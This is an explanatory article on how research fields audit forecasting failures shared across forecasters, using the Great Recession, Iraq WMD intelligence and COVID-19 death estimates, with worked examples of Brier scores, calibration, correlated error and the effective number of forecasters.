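# How research fields audit their own shared forecasting failures

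## What a shared forecasting failure is

A shared forecasting failure occurs when most forecasters in a research field miss the same outcome in the same direction. Individual forecasters often miss, but some guess too high and others too low, so consulting several of them usually gives an estimate close to the truth. Consulting more forecasters does not help in a shared failure, because their errors don't cancel out.

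Economics, intelligence and epidemiology have each had a shared forecasting failure this century. In October 2007 the research staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank, forecast that the economy would grow by 2.6 percent in 2008. It shrank by 3.3 percent. Potter (2011) conceded in *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession* that the bank's economists had missed the recession, as had most private forecasters.

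In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. Inspectors searched the country after the 2003 invasion and found no evidence of any of this beyond remnants. *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), by the WMD Commission that President George W. Bush had appointed, concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments.

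In April 2020, 140 British experts estimated how many people in the UK would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports that their median estimate was 30,000. The official count reached 75,346.

### Forecasts and how to score them

A forecast is a claim that nobody can check yet. Most forecasts are about the future, but an estimate of what a closed regime has hidden is also a forecast, since inspectors may settle it later. A conditional projection differs from a forecast because it states what would happen if certain assumptions held, for instance if a government did nothing to slow an epidemic. If the government then acts, the projection has not failed, though people often remember it as a failed forecast.

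The forecast "a recession is possible" can't be scored because it fits any outcome. A probability forecast attaches a number to the event and is usually scored with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An economist who puts the chance of a recession next year at 20 percent scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the recession comes and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 every year, which beats the economist in a recession year. But if the economist forecasts 20 percent for five years and one of them brings a recession, the economist's average is 0.16, which is better than 0.25.

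That economist is also well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, an event given a 20 percent chance each year happens one year in five. Checking calibration takes many questions, which is a problem for fields whose most important outcomes occur about once a decade.

Coverage compares the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's stated ranges with the share the forecaster said would. Based on the size of forecasters' errors between 1986 and 2006, Potter calculated a 70 percent chance that growth in 2008 would land between 1.3 and 3.9 percent. Three in ten outcomes should fall outside such a range, so a single miss is unremarkable. But growth in 2008 fell 4.6 percentage points below the bottom of the range, which was 2.6 points wide.

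Recchia and his co-authors tested coverage by asking each expert for a range with a 75 percent chance of containing the true figure. Only 36 percent of the ranges for UK deaths contained it, and 40 to 57 percent did on the three other questions, about infections and fatality rates. Members of the public did much worse (10 percent on deaths), so expertise helped. But the experts were volunteers from social media and included 65 statisticians and only 19 epidemiologists, so their record is only a rough guide to epidemiology's.

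A group's forecasts can err in one direction while its ranges still contain the outcome. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) surveyed modelers of infectious disease in the United States every week from February to May 2020. In the first four surveys, the panel's forecast of the case count at the end of the week was on average 51 percent too low. Yet the panel's 90 percent ranges contained the outcome in all thirteen weeks. The panel's forecast was an ensemble, which combines the forecasts of many people, so its range reflected the disagreement among members as well as each member's own uncertainty. This makes the range wider. For US deaths by the end of 2020, the upper end of the panel's range varied by week from 517,000 to 1.7 million.

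These scores need to be compared with a baseline forecast, a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues" that a forecaster should be able to beat. In *Economic Forecasting in the Great Recession*, Stekler and Talwar (2011) compared a no-change rule with forecasts from the 50 to 60 business economists whom *The Wall Street Journal* surveys each month. Between late 2007 and 2010, the average forecast made one quarter ahead had errors about 75 percent as large as those of the no-change rule, and the average forecast made two quarters ahead had errors over 80 percent as large. The economists modestly beat the baseline over the same period in which they missed the recession, so beating a baseline does not rule out a shared failure.

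### Noise and shared error

Five people measure a room that is exactly 500 centimeters long. Their hands slip a little, and they read 496, 503, 499, 505 and 497, which average 500. If their tapes came from a faulty batch and each read 20 centimeters short, the same slips would give 476, 483, 479, 485 and 477, which average 480. Adding another hundred people with tapes from that batch would not bring the average closer to 500.

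The slips are noise, meaning errors that differ from forecaster to forecaster and largely cancel in the average. The 20 centimeters are shared error, which goes in the same direction for everyone and so remains after averaging. Statisticians call such errors correlated. In both rounds the highest and lowest readings are 9 centimeters apart, so somebody who sees only the readings and does not know the length of the room cannot tell the good tapes from the bad ones.

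Forecasters rarely share an error as completely as that, but the more they share, the fewer independent opinions they provide. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, quantifies this with a mathematical model of judging panels. Suppose twelve judges have had such similar training that their biases correlate at 0.9, where 1 would mean identical biases. Averaging their verdicts then reduces bias about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would, so the panel's effective number of forecasters is 1.1. Averaging also shrinks random error to 0.29 of a single judge's, so the panel's verdicts are steadier than one judge's but almost as biased. The 0.9 is an illustration, and researchers would have to measure the correlation in a real field.

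Forecasters can share an error because they had the same training or because they saw the same information. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024), a paper on combining forecasts, tries to correct the bias that arises when judges have seen some of the same facts, which does not shrink as more judges are added.

Averaging forecasts is still useful. In a reply to readers, Potter pointed out that the Blue Chip consensus, an average over usually more than 50 business economists, is at least as accurate over long periods as any individual forecaster. Potter also noted how closely it had tracked the New York staff's own forecasts before the recession. Anyone who compared the two then would have been reassured by their agreement.

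A shared miss does more harm than scattered ones mainly because agreement reassures people. When forecasts scatter, users can see that nobody knows and leave a margin for error, but when forecasts agree, users take this as a sign of strength and are bad at checking where the agreement came from. *The Illusion of Consensus* found in four experiments that participants were as confident in a conclusion based on a single primary source as in one based on several independent sources, even right after saying that the conclusion with independent sources was more believable. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009), people revised their guesses about the calories in foods after seeing other people's guesses. Their confidence did not match their accuracy, and they put some trust in agreement even when the guesses were not independent of one another.

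The effect has limits. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, participants reading a mock social media feed gave agreement from one source and agreement from independent sources similar weight after a few claims, but gave independent sources more weight as they read more claims. This is mildly reassuring, but it applies only if readers can tell which claims share a source, and readers of official briefings often cannot. The WMD Commission concluded that the president's daily intelligence briefs had given the impression that many reports corroborated one another, when the reports came from very few sources.

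Shared error also concentrates the damage. If one bank's economists expect growth and another's expect a slump, at least one bank will be prepared for either outcome. If all of them expect growth, a slump will find every bank unprepared at the same time.

### Audits and other inquiries

An audit of forecasts is a systematic review, done once the outcome is clear, of what a field forecast, how wrong those forecasts were and why. It is easy to confuse with an inquiry into blame, which tries to identify people who did wrong, or an inquiry into policy, which assesses whether a government decided well.

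After the Iraq war, Britain held both a blame inquiry and something close to an audit. According to a British Academy essay, Lord Hutton, who investigated events around the suicide of a weapons expert, worked like a judge, weighing charges and then acquitting or convicting, while Lord Butler's committee on the intelligence worked more like historians reconstructing what had happened. For example, Butler's committee thought it was a mistake to tie the government's public dossier on Iraq so closely to the Joint Intelligence Committee, the body that assesses intelligence for ministers. In Butler's press statement, which appears in the Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004), his committee called the mistake collective and asked that the intelligence committee's chairman not bear personal responsibility for it.

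Others often decide what auditors may examine. The WMD Commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers had used the intelligence, and it left the question of whether Iraq had the weapons to the inspectors. The US Senate criticized intelligence and policymaking in separate reports, whereas a later British inquiry combined the two, according to an article in War on the Rocks. Britain's Liberal Democrats refused to sit on Butler's committee because they thought its remit was too narrow.

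There is still a good case for keeping the audit of a forecast separate from assigning blame and judging the decision it informed. Forecasters who expect punishment have a strong reason to hide the early drafts and private doubts that an auditor most needs to read. Forecasts and decisions can also fail separately, since a government may act sensibly on a bad forecast or foolishly on a good one. But the two are hard to separate. Butler's committee found that warnings about how little intelligence there was had been dropped between the confidential assessments and the public dossier. An auditor has to read both, because the assessments alone don't show that the warnings were dropped, and the dossier alone makes the analysts seem overconfident.

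### A common shock or a common fault

When a field's forecasters err together, auditors have to choose between two explanations. One is a common shock, an event that no forecaster could have foreseen and that made all the forecasts wrong in the same direction. The other is a fault in the field's shared methods or institutions, such as a model that everyone used, an assumption that nobody tested, or a penalty for departing from colleagues' forecasts. When the outcome first becomes known, the forecasts' scores look the same under either explanation.

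People who study these cases disagree about whether the failure was a shock or a fault, and some documents support both explanations. *The Global Financial Crisis* (Besley and Hennessy 2009), a letter answering Queen Elizabeth II's question about why nobody had noticed the crisis coming, said that many people had foreseen a crisis but nobody had foreseen its exact form, timing and ferocity, which sounds like a shock. It also called the episode "a failure of the collective imagination" and mentioned herding, which sounds like a fault. Stekler and Talwar also offered both explanations. The statistics available at the time may have made the economy look stronger than it was and would have misled anyone, or economists may have assumed an ordinary recession and ignored what earlier financial crises had shown. They added that forecasters may be reluctant to predict a recession before it is obvious,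 whatever they know. Economists at the New York Fed later found some quantitative support for the explanation that economists had made a poor assumption. Forecasters who assumed that the calm decades before the crisis were permanent could have greatly underestimated the chance of a deep recession.

Defenders of the intelligence agencies asked how anyone could have concluded that Saddam Hussein had no weapons of mass destruction, given his record and his obstruction of inspectors, and pointed out that other major services had also believed he had them. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq accepts part of this defense. It does not fault the agencies for suspecting hidden weapons or for failing to learn what only a handful of Iraqis knew. It does fault them for relying on evidence whose weaknesses were knowable at the time, and concludes that the errors were "not the result of simple bad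 luck." Such a split verdict is probably normal, since an audit can assign some of the error to each explanation.

Several kinds of evidence help with the split, and each has a catch:

- Whether anyone with the same information did better. In a large field somebody will be right by luck, so a lone success means little without a longer record behind it.
- Whether contrary evidence was available. Stekler and Talwar note that the leading economic indicators had been falling since December 2007. Hindsight makes such signals look louder than they were.
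- Whether the field's stated uncertainty allowed for the outcome. Events with a 10 percent probability should happen one time in ten, so a field that gave the outcome 10 percent may have nothing to answer for. The New York staff gave a recession as deep as the real one less than 15 percent until the fall of 2008.
- Whether the same miss has happened before. Stekler and Talwar found the same kinds of error as in earlier business cycles, above all a failure to predict the turning point. An "unforeseeable shock" that turns up at every recession is hard to believe in.

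The last kind of evidence deserves the most weight because we can learn little from a single event. If fifty economists miss one recession because of a shared error, their misses are much closer to one observation than to fifty.

Whether a shared miss came from shocks or a common fault matters because the remedies differ. Better methods are of limited use against shocks, and the sensible response is to state wider ranges and make plans that would still work after a surprise. Potter's example is the 2009 test of large US banks, in which supervisors asked whether each bank had enough capital for a recession worse than the consensus forecast. If the cause is a common fault, the field has to change how it works. A field that excuses a fault as bad luck will repeat it, and one that draws too strong a lesson from one miss may err in the opposite direction. The US agencies underestimated Iraq's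 nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War, and by the WMD Commission's account their determination not to do so again helped lead them to overestimate it in 2002.

### The steps of an audit

The work falls into five steps, and each depends on the one before it.

1. Recover what forecasters said before the outcome, with dates, from documents of the time. Memory is no substitute, since people who know how things turned out tend to recall having been less surprised than they were.
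2. Score those forecasts against the outcome and against a baseline.
3. Measure how much of the error the forecasters shared.
4. Find the cause, which means dividing the shared error between common shock and common fault.
5. Test whether the reforms worked. The WMD Commission made 74 recommendations, and only the agencies' later judgments can show whether any of them improved accuracy.

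## How to recover and score what a field forecast

An auditor should decide whose forecasts to collect before checking who was right. After a crisis, attention goes to the few people who predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) lists headlines from 2008 and 2009 such as "Dr. Doom" and "He told us so". An auditor who selects forecasters from headlines like these will find that the field did well, or that everybody failed if the selection starts from the most embarrassing quotations.

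It is safer to select forecasts by a rule that does not mention the outcome, such as including everyone who answered a particular survey in a particular month, or every report that one office issued between two dates. The rule also has to settle borderline cases. The British experts who forecast COVID-19 deaths included more statisticians than epidemiologists, so epidemiology's record could look quite different without the statisticians. If the boundary is arguable, the auditor can score the field under a narrow and a wide definition and publish both results.

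Regular surveys are the best source of dated forecasts because the same people answer the same question at fixed intervals. Where nobody has run one, the auditor has to search publications, testimony, minutes and drafts. Drafts can be more informative than finished reports. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied a Canadian government unit whose analysts included numerical probabilities for most forecasts in internal versions of their reports but removed them from the finished versions. Mandel and Barnes counted a repeated forecast only once, at its first appearance, so repetition did not give a favorite prediction extra weight.

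Most members of a field never publish a forecast of the event that later matters, and asking them afterwards what they had expected is unreliable. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which political analysts misremembered their own probabilities by 10 to 15 percentage points in the direction of what had happened.

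It is better to count the silent members separately. Suppose a field has 200 members, of whom 20 forecast growth, 5 warned of a recession and 175 forecast nothing. Then 80 percent of the forecasters missed the recession, but only 10 percent of the field made a wrong forecast. Silence is not an error when judging individuals, but it is closer to one when judging whether the field warned the public, because people who hear no warning plan for things to go on as before. In the second case, the auditor can score silent members as if they had given the baseline forecast.

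### Turning words into numbers

Many of the forecasts that an auditor recovers will contain no numbers. Sherman Kent, a founder of modern intelligence analysis, described the problem in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*. In March 1951, US agencies concluded that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Kent what odds that meant. Kent said about 65-to-35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled, because his colleagues had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20-to-80 to 80-to-20.

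No attack came, so the estimate's Brier score is 0.04 if "serious possibility" meant 20 percent and 0.64 if it meant 80 percent. The forecast was either good or much worse than always answering 50 percent, depending on which board member's interpretation the auditor uses.

Kent wanted analysts to use a table in which "probable" meant 75 percent, give or take 12 points, and "probably not" meant about 30 percent. Colleagues he called "poets" objected that this gave language a bogus precision, and Kent's scheme did not prevail. David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about most other terms.

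So an auditor can't look up what a vague phrase meant, but can measure how readers understand it. Researchers at the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that works for the US government, developed a method for this. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, describe four steps:

1. The researchers copy every unconditional forecast out of a document and stay close to the original wording, even where it is vague.
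2. Several readers go through the document and write down the probability that they think it implies for each event, whatever they believe themselves. The researchers average these numbers.
3. Other people, who have seen neither the document nor the probabilities, find out whether each event happened. They may answer that they don't know.
4. The researchers score the averaged probabilities as if the document's authors had written them.

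US agencies judged in 2007 that outside actors were "not likely" to be a major driver of violence in Iraq. Five readers put the implied chance that this was right at 70 to 85 percent. One rater later judged the forecast false, and another could not tell. The average of readers' numbers is a fair account of what the document told people if the numbers are close together, but if they are far apart, the auditor should report that the document contained no usable forecast.

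Intelligence analysts gave the MITRE team several reasons why this could not work. Some said that even in hindsight nobody can be sure what happened. The team replied that an audit of many forecasts can tolerate some wrong rulings as long as they don't favor or disfavor the forecasters, which is why the raters never see the forecasts. Others said that a warning may prompt a government to act and so prevent the event. The team proposed to measure this effect by sorting forecasts by their influence on policy and comparing the scores. Analysts also feared that scoring would punish early warnings of unlikely dangers. It does not punish warnings that give a low probability, since most of those dangers should not occur.

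Another objection was that good analysis can produce a wrong forecast and poor analysis a right one, so reviewers should judge the reasoning. Lehner and colleagues agreed for reviews of a single forecast. But such a review cannot show whether a method is accurate in general, and experts who learn only from these reviews often learn the wrong lessons because they overrate their own record. The harder it is to tell whether a forecast was accurate, the easier it is for them to do so.

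The 2012 paper covers 237 forecasts from 14 documents, nine of them from the private firm Stratfor, and the raters could settle 187 of the forecasts. When forecasts were grouped by implied probability, the share of events that happened differed from that probability by 11 percentage points on average, which is about as good as experts do when they give numbers directly. The forecasts' average distance from the outcome looked poor, at 0.36, compared with 0.5 for always answering 50 percent. The researchers attributed this to selection, since the forecasters skipped easy calls and wrote mostly about events they thought likely. Published forecasts in other fields probably lean toward hard and interesting questions too, so auditors should compare forecasters only on questions that all of them answered.

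Readers who know what happened might also read more confidence into forecasts that came true. To check, Lehner and colleagues had readers assign probabilities to the forecasts in three Stratfor documents before the outcomes were known. Calibration was about the same as for the firm's older documents (an average gap of 13 points, compared with 15), but three documents are a small sample.

### The dispute over readers' opinions

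Readers may also mix their own opinions into what they read, and researchers have disagreed about how much this matters. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) posted 99 forecasts from 41 US intelligence reports on a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies. Participants bet points on events, and the market price served as the group's probability. Five experienced analysts read the reports and inferred probabilities from them. On average, the market's probabilities were 0.30 away from the outcome, and those inferred from the reports were 0.42 away.

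Fresher news does not seem to explain the market's lead. The questions reached the market weeks or months after the reports came out, but the lead was smaller where the delay was longer, and it persisted when readers adjusted the reports' forecasts for later events. A more worrying result is that readers often disagreed about what a report had forecast. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two readers answered, their readings of the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more.

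In *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) argued that the readers had largely supplied their own opinions. Each had written down a personal forecast just before reading the report, and such a number is hard to set aside. The personal forecasts and the readings correlated at 0.52. The personal forecasts, which the readers made alone, also had nearly the same Brier score as the market (0.194 against 0.188). Mandel concluded that the study had in effect compared the market with five analysts outside it.

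Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, replied that some correlation between readers' opinions and their readings is inevitable. Someone who guesses next year's monthly temperatures in Toronto and then copies out a website's forecast will produce two sets of numbers that rise and fall together, even if the copying is perfect. Lehner and Stastny therefore compared each reader's opinions with *other* readers' readings, where bias can't be the cause. That correlation averaged 0.26, compared with 0.43 between a reader's own opinions and readings. They estimated that bias explained about 12 percent of the variation in the readings. They also denied that a report contains one correct probability, and said they had scored the reports as readers understood them.

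The reply is convincing about the size of the bias. But Mandel also found that five analysts working alone did just as well, which still weakens the claim that the market owed its lead to pooling many people's opinions. Future audits can avoid most of the problem by using more readers, including some who know nothing about the subject, not asking them for personal forecasts beforehand, and publishing the spread of the readings next to the average.

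### What numbers written at the time can show

The Canadian analysts had written their own numbers, so Mandel and Barnes did not need readers to supply them. The analysts' reports on the Middle East and Africa from 2005 to 2011 contained 3,881 judgments. About 60 percent were unconditional forecasts, 15 percent were conditional forecasts, and 25 percent explained past or current events. Mandel and Barnes dropped forecasts that had no number or no clear outcome, and a few others, leaving 1,514.

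The average Brier score was 0.074. A forecaster who gave every event a probability equal to the share of all events that happened would have scored 0.240. The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. Their main fault was underconfidence, since events they called likely happened more often than they had forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. When Mandel and Barnes restored the forecasts they had dropped for lacking numbers and counted each as 50 percent, the score rose only to 0.097.

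Tetlock and Mellers (2014) warned in *Judging political judgment* against comparing this score with those from other studies. Nearly all the forecasts (96 percent) looked less than a year ahead, and more than half earned a perfect or almost perfect score, so many of the questions may have been easy. A weather forecaster can get a good Brier score more easily in Phoenix, where the weather seldom changes, than in St. Louis. Experts rated the difficulty of the Canadian questions, but only after the events. The Canadian analysts were clearly good at the questions they faced, but the score doesn't show whether they were better forecasters than economists.

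### Baselines, data and conditions

Comparing forecasters with a baseline helps here, since both are scored on the same questions. For quantities such as growth, a no-change rule is a suitable baseline. For events, the usual baseline is the past rate of such events, so if recessions have come about once a decade, the baseline gives each year a 10 percent chance. The Canadian study's baseline of 0.240 was stricter because it used the share of events that actually happened, which nobody could have known in advance, but the analysts still beat it. An auditor should choose the baselines before calculating any scores, since anyone who tries enough simple rules will find one that beats the experts.

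Forecasters and baselines should also work from the same information. Statistical agencies revise their figures for years, so a baseline tested on today's figures for 2007 uses information that nobody had in 2007. The auditor should instead use the figures as the agencies first published them, which is also the only way to test Stekler and Talwar's suggestion that the early statistics made the economy look healthier than it was. The auditor has to decide in advance whether to score forecasts against the first published outcome or the latest revision.

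The age of a forecast matters for the same reason. This year's growth is much easier to forecast in November than in January, so auditors should compare only forecasts made at about the same time. Stastny and Lehner used the market's price from the day each reader submitted a reading, but they could do nothing about the age of the reports, so they had to run extra checks.

Conditional projections need a separate list. Lehner and colleagues left conditional statements out, and Mandel and Barnes counted them without scoring them. An auditor can go further and check whether the assumptions held. If they did, the projection can be scored with the forecasts. If they did not, it can't be scored directly, but modelers can rerun the model with what people and governments did and compare the result with the outcome. Imperial College London's March 2020 estimate of UK deaths in an unchecked epidemic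 is a projection of this kind. The Bank of England's inflation forecasts are conditional in a smaller way. They assume interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect, so evaluators must check how much of the error came from that assumption.

The auditor should use documents from the time to decide whether a number was a forecast or a projection. Otherwise forecasters could relabel any miss as a conditional projection after the fact. If they told the public they expected the number to come true, it counts as a forecast, whatever assumptions the appendix listed.

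### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Auditors know how things turned out, which makes it hard to judge what forecasters could have seen. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think a known outcome was more predictable than it was. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975) reports the original experiments. In one, students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Four groups were each told that a different outcome had occurred, and a fifth was told nothing. Students tended to give the outcome they were told a higher probability than the fifth group did, whether or not it had really occurred. In further experiments, people who knew the outcome overestimated what they would have known without being told, and what others had known.

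FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the experiments, from 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures. But the drift in the memories of Tetlock's analysts is evidence of hindsight bias in people who forecast for a living.

Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, which Fischhoff recalled in *Hindsight bias* as a strong influence on his work, showed how hindsight led people to blame a navy commander for missing warnings that lay among a mass of irrelevant signals. An auditor can guard against this bias by listing all the information forecasters had, including the evidence that pointed the wrong way. It also helps to have people rate the difficulty of questions before the outcome is known, as Tetlock and Mellers recommend, or at least to use raters who don't know the outcome.

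Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by its result. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of decisions, such as a physician's choice to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients. Students rated the physician's thinking higher when they read that the patient had survived than when they read that he had died. They knew they had all the information the physician had, and those the researchers asked agreed that the result should not count.

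Courts can also make the mistake of treating a forecast that an earthquake was unlikely as wrong because the earthquake happened. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison each for failing to warn the public. An appeals court cleared the scientists and cut the official's sentence to two years, and the reduced sentence stood.

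### Counting false alarms

Outcome bias also makes lucky forecasters look wise. After a shared failure, a few people have usually predicted it, and an auditor might conclude that the rest of the field should have too. To find out whether those few had better judgment, the auditor has to count their false alarms as well as their success.

Suppose two economists forecast the chance of a recession each year for ten years, and a recession occurs in the eighth. The bold economist says 80 percent in the third, sixth and eighth years and 10 percent in the others. The cautious economist says 10 percent every year. The table shows the sum of each economist's squared errors for each group of years, with their Brier scores in the last column.

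| | Recession year | Two years of false alarms | Seven other years | Brier score over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold economist | 0.04 | 1.28 | 0.07 | 0.139 |
| Cautious economist | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.090 |

The cautious economist has the better score over the decade, although the bold economist did far better in the recession year and is the one reporters will want to interview afterward. If the bold economist had raised only one false alarm, they would have scored 0.076 and beaten the cautious economist. So an auditor can't tell a good forecaster from a lucky one by looking at the recession year alone.

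Lerch and colleagues showed in a simulation that scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes can favor the worse forecaster. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information. Another made the same forecasts but deliberately added a large constant to each, so that every forecast was too high. Over 10,000 outcomes, the average error was 0.64 for the good forecaster and 2.51 for the biased one. But on the highest 5 percent of outcomes, the biased forecaster had the lower average error, 1.16 against 1.35. To avoid this problem, an auditor should select cases by what people forecast, examining every occasion on which someone predicted a crisis instead of every crisis that happened.

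Real forecasters show the same pattern. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, used laboratory experiments and *The Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters to show that an accurate prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. From the three years of inflation and interest rate forecasts that Denrell and Fang studied, Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, one of the few economists to predict a high inflation rate correctly. Sohn credited a visit to a jeans maker who could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 forecasters in the previous two periods. In *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, an interview that Marotta On Money reposted in 2020, Denrell said that the analyst with the most correct extreme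 forecasts had the worst overall record by far.

The explanation, according to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, is that extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them. People who overreact to a single signal predict them often and are occasionally right. This tendency across forecasters doesn't prove that any particular person who foresaw the 2008 crisis was lucky. To judge that, an auditor needs all of the person's predictions, including those from years when nothing happened. Many warnings have no date and so can never be proved wrong. The auditor should give them all the same deadline, say two years, before scoring them.

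It is better not to give extra weight to errors in bad years, even though the Brier score treats a missed catastrophe and a false alarm as equally bad and the first can be much worse. Tetlock and Mellers point out that an analyst whose only mistake was to miss World War III should not expect public praise. Extra weight, however, would reward forecasters for exaggerating the risk. If errors in recession years counted ten times as much, an economist who believed the chance of a recession was 10 percent would get the best expected score by saying 53 percent. The people who use the forecasts can account for the difference in harm themselves. If being caught unprepared is ten times as bad as preparing for nothing, it makes sense to prepare whenever the probability is above about 9 percent, so an honest forecast of 10 percent would be enough.

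## How to measure how much of the error was shared

Averaging forecasts removes noise but leaves shared error, so after scoring a field's forecasts, an auditor has to find out how much of each there was. The usual measure is the correlation between forecasters' errors, r, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together exactly.

### The error of an average

Suppose n forecasters estimate the same quantity. Each forecaster's errors average zero over many events (the forecasts are unbiased), and the squared errors average s², so s is the typical size of a miss. Any two forecasters' errors have correlation r, so the product of their errors averages rs².

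The error of the average forecast is the sum of the n errors divided by n. Squaring that sum gives n products of an error with itself, each averaging s², and n(n − 1) products of two different forecasters' errors, each averaging rs². Dividing by n² gives the error variance of the average:

[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

The term (1 − r)/n is noise that shrinks toward zero as more forecasters join, but r stays the same, so the typical error of the average can't fall below s√r.

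An average of m independent forecasts would have an error variance of s²/m. Setting this equal to the expression above and solving for m gives the effective number of forecasters, n/[1 + (n − 1)r]. This number approaches 1/r as n grows and never exceeds it. Clemen and Winkler (1985) analyzed such limits in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called them "remarkably low". The table shows the result for 50 forecasters with a typical error of 10.

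| Correlation between errors (r) | Typical error of the average | Effective number of forecasters | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 50 | none |
| 0.3 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 7.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few forecasters. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, going from 10 forecasters to 50 lowers the typical error of the average only from 6.1 to 5.6.

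Anyone who ignores the correlation between errors will be overconfident. Suppose 50 polls, each typically 10 points off on the gap between two candidates, put one candidate 3 points ahead on average. An analyst who assumes independent errors will give that candidate a 98 percent chance of winning, but one who assumes a correlation of 0.3 will say 70 percent. *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2023) reports that forecasts of Hillary Clinton's chance of beating Donald Trump in the 2016 US presidential election ranged from 71 to over 99 percent. Forecasters using the same polls can differ that much if they make different assumptions about shared error.

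### Estimating the correlation

To estimate r, the auditor subtracts the outcome from each forecast and correlates the resulting errors across many events. Correlating the forecasts themselves is easier but misleading. Two good weather forecasters publish temperatures that rise and fall together because the weather does, whether or not they make the same mistakes.

Correlations between experts' opinions don't directly measure shared error, because experts also agree when they are right. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. If the economic figures held for errors, no number of modelers would be worth more than 1.2 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) does measure errors, and found a correlation of 0.77 between AI models that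 make forecasts. It puts the worth of three such models at about 1.3 independent forecasters, but that is the ceiling for any number of models. The formula gives 1.2 for three.

A low correlation between forecasters' errors isn't always a good sign. In Broomell and Budescu's model of how experts combine evidence, careless experts correlate less than careful ones because each adds random error. For example, 50 careless forecasters with a typical error (s) of 10 and a correlation (r) of 0.3 have an effective number of 3.2, while 50 careful ones with a typical error of 7.1 and a correlation of 0.6 have an effective number of only 1.6. Yet the careful group's average is slightly more accurate, with a typical error of 5.5 against 5.6. The effective number compares a group with its own members, so it can make a group of poor forecasters look good. An auditor should therefore also report the size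 of the shared error, s√r, which is about 5.5 in both groups.

### Splitting the error of a single event

One event is too little to estimate r, but an auditor can still divide the error that occurred. Page, in *Leveraging Diversity*, gives the rule, which he calls the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

The spread is the average squared distance between the forecasts and their own average. Suppose five economists forecast growth of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8 percent, and the economy shrinks by 4 percent. Their average forecast, 1.4 percent, misses by 5.4 points, so its squared error is 29.16. The five individual squared errors are 25.00, 27.04, 29.16, 31.36 and 33.64, which average 29.24. The difference between 29.24 and 29.16 is 0.08, which equals the spread, so averaging the forecasts removed less than 0.3 percent of the squared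 error.

Page gives an example of the opposite case, using guesses at a steer's weight collected by the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. The individual guesses had an average squared error of 2,956.0 and a spread of 2,955.4, so nearly all the error was noise and the squared error of the average guess was only 0.6.

The rule holds for any set of numbers, but only for squared error and a family of related measures. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) proves that it fails for all other measures. An auditor who scores forecasts by absolute error therefore can't use it.

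The spread is the only part of the rule that forecasters can calculate before they know the outcome. If the economy had grown by 1.5 percent, the same five forecasts would still have had a spread of 0.08, but the squared error of their average would have been 0.01. As with the faulty tape measures, close agreement did not show how large the error was.

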